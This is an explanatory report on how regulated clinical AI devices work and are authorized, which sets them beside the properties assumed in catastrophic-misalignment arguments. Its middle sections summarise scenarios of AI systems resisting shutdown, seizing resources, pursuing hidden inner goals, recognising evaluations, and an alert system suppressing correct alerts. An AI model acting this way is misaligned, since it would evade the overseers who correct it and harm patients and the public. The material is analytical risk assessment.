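# What regulated clinical AI devices do, and how they compare with the systems in catastrophic-misalignment scenarios

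## What counts as a regulated clinical AI device

An AI-enabled device is a product that the law treats as a medical device and that uses machine learning or another kind of AI for its medical purpose. A typical one estimates from a head CT scan how likely the patient is to have a bleed, and moves the scan up a radiologist's queue if the estimate is high. Others outline tumours, sharpen blurred images or detect irregular heart rhythms in data from a wearable sensor. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell such products. Its list of them begins in 1995 and now includes well over a thousand, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

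"AI" also covers the much more capable systems in catastrophic-misalignment scenarios, where a system pursues aims its makers did not intend and causes large-scale, lasting harm. How much the medical products have in common with those systems depends on how the products work and who acts on their output.

### Training and running a model

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers in it, called parameters. Image models of the kind common in radiology can have millions. To train one, engineers collect examples, such as head scans that radiologists have already labelled as showing a bleed or not. They start with more or less random parameters, feed in a scan as a grid of brightness values, and get back a number between 0 and 1. A second formula, the loss, measures how far that number lies from the correct label. Calculus then gives the direction in which a small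 change to each parameter would reduce the loss, and the training program takes a small step that way:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss averaged over a batch of examples, and η for the step size. The program repeats this over many batches until the loss stops falling. The parameters come to reflect whatever separates the two groups of scans, without anyone writing in a rule such as "fresh blood looks bright on CT". The differences they reflect can include accidental ones, such as a marking that one hospital prints on its images.

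Most finished models are locked, meaning their parameters stay as the maker set them, so one patient's scan doesn't affect how the model processes the next. The software converts each scan into numbers, carries out a fixed sequence of arithmetic and returns a result, such as 0.83.

The software treats a result such as 0.83 as positive only if it is above a set value, called the decision threshold. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the software marks positive, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the software marks negative. A lower threshold catches more patients with the condition but also raises more false alarms, so the maker has to balance sensitivity against specificity.

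Clinicians can't judge how far to trust a flag from sensitivity and specificity alone, because that also depends on how common the condition is. Suppose a hospital uses software with 90 percent sensitivity and specificity to check 1,000 head scans, 50 of which show a bleed. The software flags 45 of the bleeds and misses five. It also flags 95 of the 950 scans without a bleed, so about two in three flags are false alarms.

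### When software is a medical device

Under section 201(h) of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software is a device if its maker intends it for the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention of disease. *FDA Oversight* (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025), a brief for the Bipartisan Policy Center, gives the example of a program that transcribes a doctor's notes. The program probably falls outside FDA's remit, but if it starts to suggest diagnoses, FDA could regulate that function as a device. The software may run on its own on a hospital server or a phone, or inside hardware such as an ultrasound scanner.

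Congress narrowed the definition in December 2016 with the 21st Century Cures Act. The Act excluded software for running a health facility, software that encourages a healthy lifestyle without reference to disease, electronic patient records, and programs that only store, transfer or display data. It also excluded some clinical decision support, which is software that helps a health professional decide what to do about a patient. This last exclusion is the hard one to apply. FDA's non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains the four conditions, all of which such software must meet to be excluded.

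To avoid being classed as a device, the software must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a signal or pattern from a sensor system such as the leads of an electrocardiogram. Even sharpening an image or measuring something in it makes the software a device in FDA's reading, so image-reading AI stays under FDA's authority however simple the task and however closely a radiologist supervises it. The distinction can be less clear for other data. One blood glucose result from a laboratory is ordinary medical information, while the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, and FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two.

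Next, the software must work from the kinds of medical information clinicians already use, such as symptoms, test results, discharge summaries and clinical guidelines. The information's relevance to the patient's care must rest on well-understood and accepted sources.

The third condition is that the software supports a health professional's judgment, for example by ranking treatment options, and does not replace or direct it. Software that advises patients or their carers fails this condition and remains a device.

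Finally, the professional must be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently rather than rely primarily on the software. FDA recommends a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. It also holds that software for urgent decisions fails this condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. The FDA webinar slides *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) connect this to automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's suggestion. A clinician may follow bad advice, or may fail to act because no prompt appeared, and time pressure makes both more likely. A sepsis alarm informs urgent decisions, so it is a device even if it uses only the patient's record.

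None of the four conditions depends on whether the software uses AI. FDA's guidance lists machine learning among the methods that excluded software might use, and should describe if it does. Hospitals can therefore run clinical AI that FDA has never reviewed, so the list of authorized devices does not cover all AI in medicine.

FDA moved part of this boundary in 2026. It published a revised guidance on January 6 and replaced it with a reissued version on January 29. The previous version, from 2022, had treated a risk score for a specific disease as a diagnostic output, which made the software a device. The new text drops that statement. It still says that software giving one specific output or directive fails the third condition, but where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, FDA now intends not to enforce the device rules. Lawyers call this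 enforcement discretion. FDA illustrates it with pairs of nearly identical products:

| FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules | FDA keeps its oversight |
|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a specific antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
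| Drafts a report summary, with a diagnostic recommendation, from a radiologist's findings | Also analyses the image to produce the findings |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation of care |

Commentators disagree somewhat about how much this changes. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes a softer stance on single recommendations within the same overall approach. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, see a more expansive reading of the exemption, which FDA adopted without asking for public comment, and they question whether the agency has to some extent put innovation ahead of patient safety. Risk scores that nobody has properly validated can hurt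 patients. Gonzalez and Newberger also point out that FDA can withdraw its discretion, because it has not said that these products fall outside the law, and that the guidance leaves a gap between "future" events and the next 24 hours.

Covington's description fits image-reading software better, because the first condition still applies. The practical change is for tools that make predictions or recommendations from a patient's record, which makers may now sell without FDA review when the tools give a single answer.

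### Risk classes, routes to market and intended use

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes. Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, are low risk. Class II devices are moderate risk and include most AI-enabled devices. Class III devices sustain life or pose a significant risk. Manufacturers in every class must register, report adverse events and run a quality management system, and the requirements they must meet before sale are stricter for higher classes.

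Authorization, the permission to market a device, has three main routes. Most Class II devices take the first, 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that its product is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already lawfully on the market. The comparison covers intended use, technological characteristics and performance testing. Sandalow and colleagues note that clearance often requires no clinical trial. Clearance is therefore evidence that a product performs comparably to its predicate, but by itself it provides little evidence about whether patients do better when a hospital installs the product.

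A new kind of device has no predicate. If its risk is low or moderate, the maker can request a De Novo grant, which creates a new device type and special controls, the safety requirements specific to that type. Later products can use the first one as their predicate. Class III devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route, which requires the maker to supply clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness. Lenz (2025), in *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*, calculated that 96 percent of the AI-enabled devices on FDA's list in July 2025 came through 510(k) clearance, 3 percent through De Novo grants and 1 percent through premarket approval.

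On every route, the maker has to state the product's intended use, meaning what it is for, which patients it is used on, and who uses it. FDA distinguishes the general purpose from the "indications for use", which name the conditions, patients and settings, but both limit what it authorizes. It reviews evidence only for that use. For example, two companies could build nearly the same bleed detector, one for triage and the other as a diagnostic aid. The triage product would move suspicious cases up the queue without giving a diagnosis. The two products would need different evidence, and the first company could not start selling its product as a diagnostic aid without going back to FDA.

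Intended use can also decide whether a product is a device. On the same day as the decision-support guidance, FDA revised its policy on wellness products. According to Gonzalez and Newberger, a wearable that estimates blood pressure with an optical sensor may now avoid device review if the maker offers the reading solely for wellness and meets several other conditions, including that the product does not guide medical treatment. The same wearable would be a medical device if its maker claimed it could detect hypertension.

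The Congressional Research Service notes that under this system, FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and assumes it will stay largely the same. Software changes more often than this approach assumes, and a maker generally has to make another submission for a significant change unless FDA has authorized a plan for it in advance.

### The European route

The European Union has no central agency that authorizes devices. Instead, the maker puts a CE mark on its product to declare that it meets EU law. For all but the lowest-risk devices, the maker first needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent testing organisation designated by a national authority. The EU's AI Act adds requirements on matters such as bias, robustness and transparency for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including AI-enabled devices that need a notified body's assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*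 (2026), which amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed those requirements for medical devices to 2 August 2028. The notified body will check them as part of the device's ordinary assessment. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify which of the Act's duties may be reduced because device law already gives equivalent protection. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that a model of device already on the market before the 2028 date can stay there without meeting the new requirements until its design changes significantly. The amendment removed only machinery from the Act's direct requirements, but a Commission proposal of December 2025 would move medical devices to the same part of the Act as machinery. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, the high-risk requirements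 would then apply to medical devices only if the Commission adopted a further act to that effect. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the European Parliament's public health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the proposal. The German testing association TÜV-Verband warns that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients.

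### Permission, construction and use

An authorization specifies the uses for which a company may market a product. If FDA has cleared a program only to reorder a radiologist's queue, the company may not market it for diagnosis. The clearance does not establish how the model produces its flags or whether it computes more than the screen displays. Evidence on both points comes from technical descriptions and tests of what data go in, what comes out, whether the parameters can change, and which other systems the software can operate.

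Neither kind of document records how radiologists use a device in practice. They may read the unflagged scans as carefully as before, or they may come to treat the absence of a flag as reassurance. Trials, incident reports and hospital records can show which of these happens and how often. The wording of an authorization is not enough to establish that a clinician checks the device's output, which requires evidence from clinics, or that the device cannot plan, which requires technical evidence.

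## What scenarios of catastrophic misalignment assume

Each step in an argument about catastrophic misalignment assumes something about how the AI system works. Together, these assumptions provide a list of properties to look for when assessing technical evidence about a device. Most of the arguments concern a system that has a badly chosen goal and finds effective ways to reach it, including ways around the people who try to stop it. They were developed with systems far more capable than a bleed detector in mind.

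### From a harmless goal to harmful behaviour

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that an AI system with a harmless goal can still cause harm. He claimed that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources unless their designers prevent it. He called these tendencies "drives".

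In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom restated the idea as two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end, so a very intelligent machine need not be wise or kind. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that a few intermediate goals are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

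One of his examples is a machine whose only final goal is to calculate decimals of pi. It will calculate fewer of them if someone shuts it down or gives it a different goal. It will calculate more if it has more computers, and people may be using the materials and energy that those computers need. The machine therefore has reasons to resist people and take their resources, even though it doesn't hate them or fear death.

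Even an agent with a modest goal may have a reason to keep gathering resources. Bostrom imagines one that has to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it may still see a small chance that it miscounted or that one is defective, so it can raise its chance of success by checking and rechecking. Each check gains less than the one before, but the agent will continue, and gather resources for further checks, as long as no other action has a higher expected value.

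Bostrom qualifies the thesis. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence, and one without readily available technology may find that extra resources are not worth the effort of acquiring them. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares call the earlier arguments intuitively compelling but primarily philosophical, and set out to formalize them. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin points out that Bostrom's version depends on what it means to "promote" a goal, and examines whether philosophers' proposed accounts of this can support it. A more basic limitation for medical devices is that the thesis describes what would be useful to an agent with a goal. It doesn't establish whether a particular program has a goal or ever works out what would be useful.

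Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, puts more weight on how people state the goal. Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* recounts Russell's best-known medical example, in which a machine told to cure cancer as quickly as possible might induce tumours in the entire population so that it could run trials in parallel. The plan follows the instruction, but the instruction left out everything else that people care about. Russell gives a similar example in the World Economic Forum interview *What is AI?* (2022). A machine told to reverse ocean acidification might use a catalytic reaction that consumes a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Its makers could add a rule about oxygen, and then others about fish and seaweed, but they could never be sure that the list was complete.

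Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, argues that a highly competent machine and people who specify their preferences imperfectly are together enough for catastrophe. The machine doesn't need to be conscious or invent its own goals. But the machine in the cancer example would have to be competent enough both to think of the parallel trials and to get something that causes tumours into billions of people. As a remedy, Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain what people want and treat human behaviour as evidence about it. He reports that, under certain assumptions, such a machine has no incentive to prevent people from switching it off, because their decision to do so is evidence that it is doing something they dislike.

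### Carlsmith's argument

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) set out the case as six premises that readers can dispute one at a time. First, by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems with three properties, described below. Second, people will have strong incentives to build and deploy them. Third, building such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building ones that would do so but still look attractive to deploy. Fourth, some deployed systems will seek power in these ways with a large impact, for example by together causing more than $1 trillion of damage. Fifth, this will grow until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power. Sixth, that loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

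The probability of each premise is conditional on the earlier ones being true, so the probability that all six are true is the product of these conditional probabilities. Carlsmith's rough estimates gave a product of about 5 percent in 2021, and he raised that figure to more than 10 percent in May 2022. He describes these figures as subjective and highly unstable.

The first of the three properties, advanced capability, means that the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that give significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. Agentic planning means that the system uses a model of how the world behaves to plan how to achieve its objectives, and then carries out those plans. Strategic awareness means that this model is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. Such a system could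 predict the results of resisting a shutdown about as well as a person could, and would use the prediction in its plans.

Carlsmith separates power-seeking from other harmful behaviour. He imagines an AI system controlling an electricity grid that, because of a fault in its objectives, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. People in the other town might suffer badly, but engineers could still take the system offline. Similarly, a nuclear meltdown does great damage, but the contamination doesn't actively resist cleanup. The grid system would be far more dangerous if it hacked into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted the engineers.

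He also considers the objection that many people plan well without seeking much power. He answers that gaining power is hard for most people and limited by law. Most would cross the street to collect a billion-dollar cheque, even though few devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company. He gives more weight to the possibility that training could produce systems that plan but never consider seizing power. He regards the link between bad objectives and power-seeking as an empirical claim, and as one of the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead.

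Recent official documents treat loss of control as an unresolved risk. Yoshua Bengio led more than 100 experts in writing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published on 3 February, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. According to the summary in heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, AI systems have become better at operating autonomously, which makes it harder for people to intervene and limit damage. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (July 2026) lists loss-of-control assessment as a research subject.

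### Six properties to look for

Together, these arguments rely on six properties that someone could look for in a product. The most basic is an objective about the state of the world, such as fewer cancer cases or more decimals of pi. Without such an objective, survival and resources would serve no purpose. A training loss is different, because the finished program can run without computing it. Carlsmith doesn't require the objective to be written as a formula, so the lack of a formula in the code doesn't prove that a product has no objective.

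A system has to plan, by predicting the consequences of possible actions, to work out that an intermediate goal such as avoiding shutdown would serve its objective. Carlsmith excludes programs that only write out a plan on request, because the system must use the plan to choose its own actions. But trial and error can sometimes produce similar behaviour. In an experiment he describes, OpenAI trained two simulated teams to play hide-and-seek, rewarding them only for staying hidden or for seeing the other team. The hiders learned to lock blocks in place as barriers. When the seekers used a ramp to get past the barriers, the hiders learned to take the ramp first. It is unclear how much planning this involved, so evidence that a program doesn't plan is stronger when it comes with a check on what its training rewarded.

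The third property is a model of the world that includes the system and its overseers. A system needs this to deceive people or resist correction deliberately. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adds a related precondition, situational awareness, to Carlsmith's argument. This means that some systems will know that they are AI systems, and whether they are in training or in use. Russell's cancer machine could start its trials without any of this, but it would then be easier to stop, because its plans would not account for the people trying to stop it.

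To carry out any plan, a system also needs a way to act beyond its task. The later premises in Carlsmith's argument, where the damage spreads, depend on what the system has access to. He treats access as part of a system's circumstances rather than its design, and notes that keeping a computer off the internet rules out some kinds of hacking. Even a program that controls no physical equipment and only answers questions can affect the world through people who follow its advice.

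Self-directed learning plays a large part in Omohundro's argument, because he expects advanced systems to improve their own abilities, but Carlsmith's argument doesn't need it. Such learning matters most in scenarios where a system is fairly harmless at release and becomes dangerous afterwards.

The last property is broad capability, which explains why people might fail to contain the system. A machine that is good at only one thing will usually meet some obstacle it can't overcome. Breadth is only a rough measure of how hard a system is to contain, however, because which tasks it can do matters more than how many. Carlsmith notes that a system specialized in hacking could copy itself widely, and one specialized in biology could design a new virus.

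| Property | What to look for in a product |
|---|---|
| An objective about the state of the world | Whether the running software scores how things turn out, such as a patient's blood glucose, or only produces an output such as a probability |
| Planning | Whether it generates several possible actions, predicts their results and chooses between them |
| A model of the world that includes the system and its overseers | Whether its inputs or training data contain information about the software and the people supervising it |
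| Means of action beyond the task | Which machines, records, networks and accounts it can change, and whom it can contact |
| Learning it directs itself | Whether its parameters or stored memory change in use, and whether the software chooses what it learns from |
| Broad capability | What it can do well outside its intended use |

A system can have some of these without the others. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, plans its moves, but its model of the world covers only the Go board. Some automated insulin controllers also plan in a narrow sense, by comparing the predicted effects of possible doses on blood glucose.

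### Planning with fixed parameters

Most medical devices use locked models, but a locked model can still plan. AlphaGo's parameters, for example, can stay fixed during a match while the program searches through possible moves and replies. Planning doesn't require a program to learn, that is, to change the function it computes.

General-purpose AI agents often work this way too. A company trains a large language model, which produces text, and then fixes its parameters. Separate software gives the model a task and a description of the tools it can use. When the model writes a command, the software runs it and adds the result to the model's next input. This repeats until the task ends. The agent can try something, find that it failed and choose another approach without any change to its parameters, and it can save notes in a file for later. Fixed parameters still have some safety value. Carlsmith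 thinks they make it easier to control what new abilities a system gains from its inputs.

Some general-purpose agents of 2026 have several of the six properties. They plan across many steps, perform well in many fields and, when their users allow it, run commands on other computers. Fattahi's (2026) summary in *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions AI agents that reached the top 5 percent in cybersecurity competitions. As evidence about the third property, it lists the report's finding that models have learned to distinguish safety evaluations from deployment. When a model recognises a test, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence about what it will do elsewhere, although it doesn't necessarily behave better because it recognises the test.

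### A causal test for agency

Writers on AI disagree about what counts as an agent. Russell counts anything that perceives and acts, including a thermostat. A bleed detector is also an agent by that definition, so the word doesn't distinguish it from the systems in the catastrophe scenarios. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a narrower definition, in which an agent is a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe will block the water, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't change if someone installed a wider pipe.

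Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The mouse can step left or right, but there is ice, so it ends up where it intended with probability p = 0.75 and slides the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. If the mouse steps right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

Stepping left gives 0.30, so the mouse should step right. If the ice gets worse and p falls to 0.25, the same formula gives 0.30 for stepping right and 0.70 for stepping left. A mouse that has learned about the ice will then step left in order to slide right. Kenton and colleagues treat the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the location of the cheese as separate variables that an experimenter can change. If changing the ice or the cheese leads to a different decision rule, there is a causal link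 from that variable to the rule. Their method uses these links to identify which parts of a system make decisions and what those decisions aim at.

The same test works for software that flags suspected bleeds. If a technician mistakenly changes the connection so that a flag sends the scan to the bottom of the radiologist's queue instead of the top, the finished model receives the same brightness values, does the same arithmetic and returns the same 0.83. That is still above the threshold, so the software flags the scan, and a patient with a bleed waits longer. This continues until a person notices. A clerk who sorted the queue by hand would act differently after learning of the change, but the model doesn't adapt, so by this definition it isn't an agent.

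Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on whether the test includes the process that made it. In Kenton and colleagues' example, someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The existing thermostat behaves as before, so it does not count as an agent by itself. But designers who knew about the alteration would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its creation process does count as one.

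For the bleed detector, the answer depends on how much of that process one includes. The training program compares the model's output with radiologists' labels and doesn't use the queue. If engineers ran it again after the rewiring, with the same labelled scans, they would get roughly the same model, so the training program alone doesn't adapt. The engineers would adapt once they heard about the delays, and could correct the connection or change the labels. The maker and its product together count as an agent because of the people involved.

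The answer would be different with reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts a model according to rewards for the results of its actions. Suppose the maker had trained the model this way in a working queue, rewarding it each time a patient with a bleed got a prompt reading. After the rewiring, further training would favour a model that flagged the normal scans and not the bleeds. This training process would count as an agent, though the model it produced generally would not once it was locked.

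A negative result doesn't show that a system is safe. A locked model could carry out a harmful strategy that it acquired in training, without adapting to anything new. Kenton and colleagues stress that much of the goal-directedness of simple agents comes from the process that creates them. A system with fixed parameters can also test positive. A language-model agent that could read the queue's records, find that flagged scans were going to the bottom, and then flag different ones would be adapting to the changed effect of its actions. The test therefore has to cover the whole system as it runs, including any memory and tools.

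### Whether tools become agents

Even if a product is plainly a tool today, its successors may not be. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in 2018, in a passage that Carlsmith quotes, that "autonomous agent AIs are what we and the free market want". Drivers would rather arrive without driving than get good directions from a map application. Similarly, a flag on a scan is useful to patients only as a step towards treatment. Branwen accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the demand for them to remain.

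Eric Drexler, by contrast, argued in 2019 that many specialised AI services, each with a bounded task, could provide what people hope to get from one general agent. Carlsmith agrees that specialisation has advantages. A system skilled at one kind of scientific research, but not at hacking, persuasion or military strategy, seems to him much less dangerous and about as useful for curing cancer. He also thinks people have often been wrong to claim that AI will need some human ability for a task because humans use it.

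Carlsmith's reservation is that bounded services can combine to form an agent. He imagines a company that automates its chief executive's planning with several models. One proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of people would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. Together the models pursue the company's earnings, though none does so by itself. People could carry out some of the steps as a check, but Carlsmith expects companies to come under pressure to remove these people from the process if they are slower than the software. A regulator that reviewed each model separately could miss what the models do together.

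Both sides have some support by 2026. Companies do sell general-purpose agents, as Branwen's argument would predict. Medical devices have stayed closer to Drexler's picture, at least formally, because FDA authorizes each one for a stated use. If a maker turned a triage product into one that orders treatment, the new authorization should leave a public record, but there may be no such record when a hospital connects separate products.

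Training might also produce an agent that nobody designed. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term mesa-optimizer, or inner optimizer, for a trained model that itself searches for ways to meet some goal. Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce the loss, but doesn't specify what kind of computation the model should use to do so. If planning helps to reduce the loss, training may produce a model that plans. The model's goal might differ from the one its makers intended, as long as both lead to similar behaviour on the training examples. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares this process to natural selection, which favoured reproduction and eventually produced humans, who plan for goals of their own.

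Carlsmith thinks inner planning is more likely in sophisticated systems and in tasks where planning is useful, and warns that designers may be unable to tell whether it has developed. By that reasoning, the risk is low for a bleed detector. It processes one scan and returns one number, and during training that number had no effect on which scan came next, so the model would have gained little from planning ahead. There is more reason for concern about a large model trained to complete long tasks, where early actions affect what it can do later.

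### Harm without an agent

Some scenarios of lost control don't involve a power-seeking system. Russell describes a future in which people let machines manage more and more of civilisation and gradually lose the ability to do it themselves. E. M. Forster imagined something similar in his 1909 story *The Machine Stops*. Russell suggests that well-designed machines might offer to do less so that people stay capable. But people may choose machines that help a little more than is good for them, because effort is tiring. According to heise, the International AI Safety Report classes threats to human autonomy, a related concern, as a systemic risk.

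A hospital could follow this path with ordinary software. Suppose it installs a program that reads one kind of scan well. Its radiologists read fewer of those scans unaided and get less practice, and trainees may never become good at them. The hospital then plans its staffing around the program. Each decision can be sensible given the ones before it, but after some years there may be nobody left who could spot the program's errors or do the work if the supplier withdrew it. Whether clinicians lose skills in this way is a question for studies of devices in use. The scenario requires only that the program be good enough for people to come to depend on it, and the program need not have any of the six properties.

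Social media feeds are an intermediate case. Russell argues in the World Economic Forum interview that an algorithm rewarded for clicks can learn to change users' preferences so that they are more likely to click on what comes next. He bases this on mathematical models, since the companies hold the data that would show how far it happens. Such an algorithm has an objective about how people behave, but it needs no broad capability or model of its overseers. Something similar could happen in medicine if a maker retrained an alert system to maximise the share of alerts that clinicians accept. The system might then issue more of the alerts that clinicians already agree with and suppress correct ones that would have surprised them.

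Simple errors can also do harm on a large scale. If a locked model misses a certain kind of bleed, it will tend to miss it in every hospital that uses the same version. Carlsmith regards harm from systems that don't seek power as easier to contain, because they won't resist when people try to stop them. In medicine, containing such harm depends on someone comparing the software's output with what happened to patients, and on clinicians who can still read the scans without the software.

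## Counts from the public registers

No public source gives enough technical detail to check every AI-enabled device for the six properties. FDA's list is the closest thing to a census. Each row represents one authorization and has six fields: decision date, submission number, device name, company, the medical panel that led the review, and a three-letter product code for the type of device. Researchers have counted these rows and, in some studies, used the public documents for the authorizations to work out what the devices do.

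### What is on the FDA list

Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, copied the whole list on 15 October 2026. It held 1,614 authorizations, the latest from June 2026. Of these, 42 date from before 2016 and 335 from 2025. The annual number grew by about 35 percent a year between 2016 and 2025. More than 60 percent of the entries date from 2023 or later, so a study that stopped before 2023 covers less than 40 percent of the list.

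There are fewer products than entries, because a new version that needs its own authorization gets its own entry. Alshahrani removed version numbers and generic words such as "software" from the device names and merged the matches, which left 1,195 devices. Aidoc, which makes triage software, has 35 entries but only six product names, mostly because FDA cleared its software separately for different findings. Neither the number of entries nor the number of products is a count of AI models, since one product can contain several.

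The FDA's radiology panel led the review of 1,230 entries, or 76.2 percent. The cardiovascular panel led 9.5 percent and the neurology panel 4.5 percent. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* reported almost the same share for radiology, 75.9 percent, in an earlier snapshot of 952 devices. Some large fields of medicine hardly appear. *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations* (Golshani and Joseph, 2026) counted nine authorizations in pathology, four in obstetrics and gynaecology, and none under a psychiatry panel up to the end of 2025. But a panel is an administrative category, so a psychiatric tool could be listed under another panel, and emergency doctors or neurologists may be the main users of a stroke alert that the radiology panel reviewed.

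Researchers disagree about whether radiology's share of authorizations is falling. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026) reports a drop from 85.5 percent in 2020–2022 to 77.5 percent in 2023–2025, and calls it the first significant decline on record. Golshani and Joseph, who also analysed 1,430 authorizations through 2025, saw no sustained downward trend in the yearly shares. Alshahrani's comparison largely reconciles the two findings, because radiology made up 75.4 percent of all entries before 2023 and about the same share since, which makes 2020–2022 look more like an unusual peak. The number of radiology authorizations is still rising, as are the numbers for newer groups such as software that detects polyps during colonoscopy, home tests for sleep apnoea, and surgical navigation systems.

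The mix of routes has barely changed since the July 2025 list that Lenz analysed. 510(k) clearances now make up 96.2 percent of entries, and there are 40 De Novo grants and 21 premarket approvals. In 2018, FDA granted a De Novo request for software that alerts stroke teams when a CT scan suggests a blocked large artery. By mid-2026, 27 companies had obtained 85 further clearances under the same product code. The special controls that FDA wrote for the first product therefore influence the evidence behind many later triage devices.

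Five product codes account for nearly half of the list:

| Type of device (product code) | Entries |
|---|---|
| Automated radiological image processing software (QIH) | 305 |
| Radiological image processing systems (LLZ) | 161 |
| Diagnostic ultrasound systems (IYN) | 124 |
| CT systems (JAK) | 103 |
| Magnetic resonance systems (LNH) | 100 |

The stroke-alert code comes next, with 86 entries.

Scanners and other imaging systems account for 399 entries, or 24.7 percent. The figure is approximate because Alshahrani sorted the entries by code without reviewing each device, and a few of them are accessories to scanners. According to Alshahrani, AI in these machines typically reconstructs the image, reduces noise, helps with positioning, selects scan settings or takes measurements. Hospital staff may be less aware of AI inside a scanner than of a separate program with its own window, but nobody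 has studied this directly.

### Measuring, outlining and improving images

A product code such as "automated radiological image processing software" covers too many functions to identify what a product does. In *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices*, Singh, Bapna and colleagues (2025) therefore grouped 1,016 authorizations up to December 2024 into 736 devices and sorted them by clinical purpose, type of data and AI function. According to Carey's *New taxonomy clarifies function and data inputs of AI medical devices*, the team first went through the product codes and could give all the devices under a code the same label if they clearly did the same thing, as with the codes for triage software. The team also used FDA's public summaries.

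The study found that 84.1 percent of the devices help to assess patients, for example in diagnosis or monitoring. The others help with an intervention, such as planning surgery or radiotherapy. The study also separated AI that analyses data from AI that helps to generate it. Devices that use AI for analysis make up 85.6 percent of the total, including, for example, an ultrasound machine that makes its pictures without AI but uses AI to measure them.

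Freyer, Buch and colleagues (2026), in *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices*, restate the results by function:

| Function | What the device produces | Share of devices |
|---|---|---|
| Quantification and localization | An outline of an organ or lesion, or a measurement such as its volume | 58.0% |
| Triage | A yes-or-no result that moves a case up the queue | 11.4% |
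| Image enhancement | A clearer image | 11.4% |
| Diagnosis | A score or category for the whole scan or recording | 6.4% |
| Detection | Marks on suspicious areas | 6.1% |
| Detection and diagnosis | Both marks and a score or category | 5.4% |
| Prediction | The risk of a future event or disease | 1.5% |

Carey reports slightly different numbers, with 65 percent of the analysing devices in the first group and 12.9 percent in triage. Analysing devices make up 85.6 percent of the total, so these shares come to about 56 and 11 percent of all devices. The shares in the table are probably a little higher because its total leaves out devices that guide a person in acquiring an image or that generate synthetic data. The table has no row for those devices, and its shares already add up to about 100 percent.

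On either basis, more than half of the devices measure or outline something. Triage, detection and diagnosis together account for about 29 percent of devices, half as many as measurement and outlining. Medical AI is often summarised as "image classifiers", which is misleading if it suggests software that takes in a picture and returns the name of a disease. The term describes the computation more accurately, because a program that outlines a tumour often does so by classifying each pixel as tumour or not. But its user receives a shape or a volume, and still has to decide what that means for the patient.

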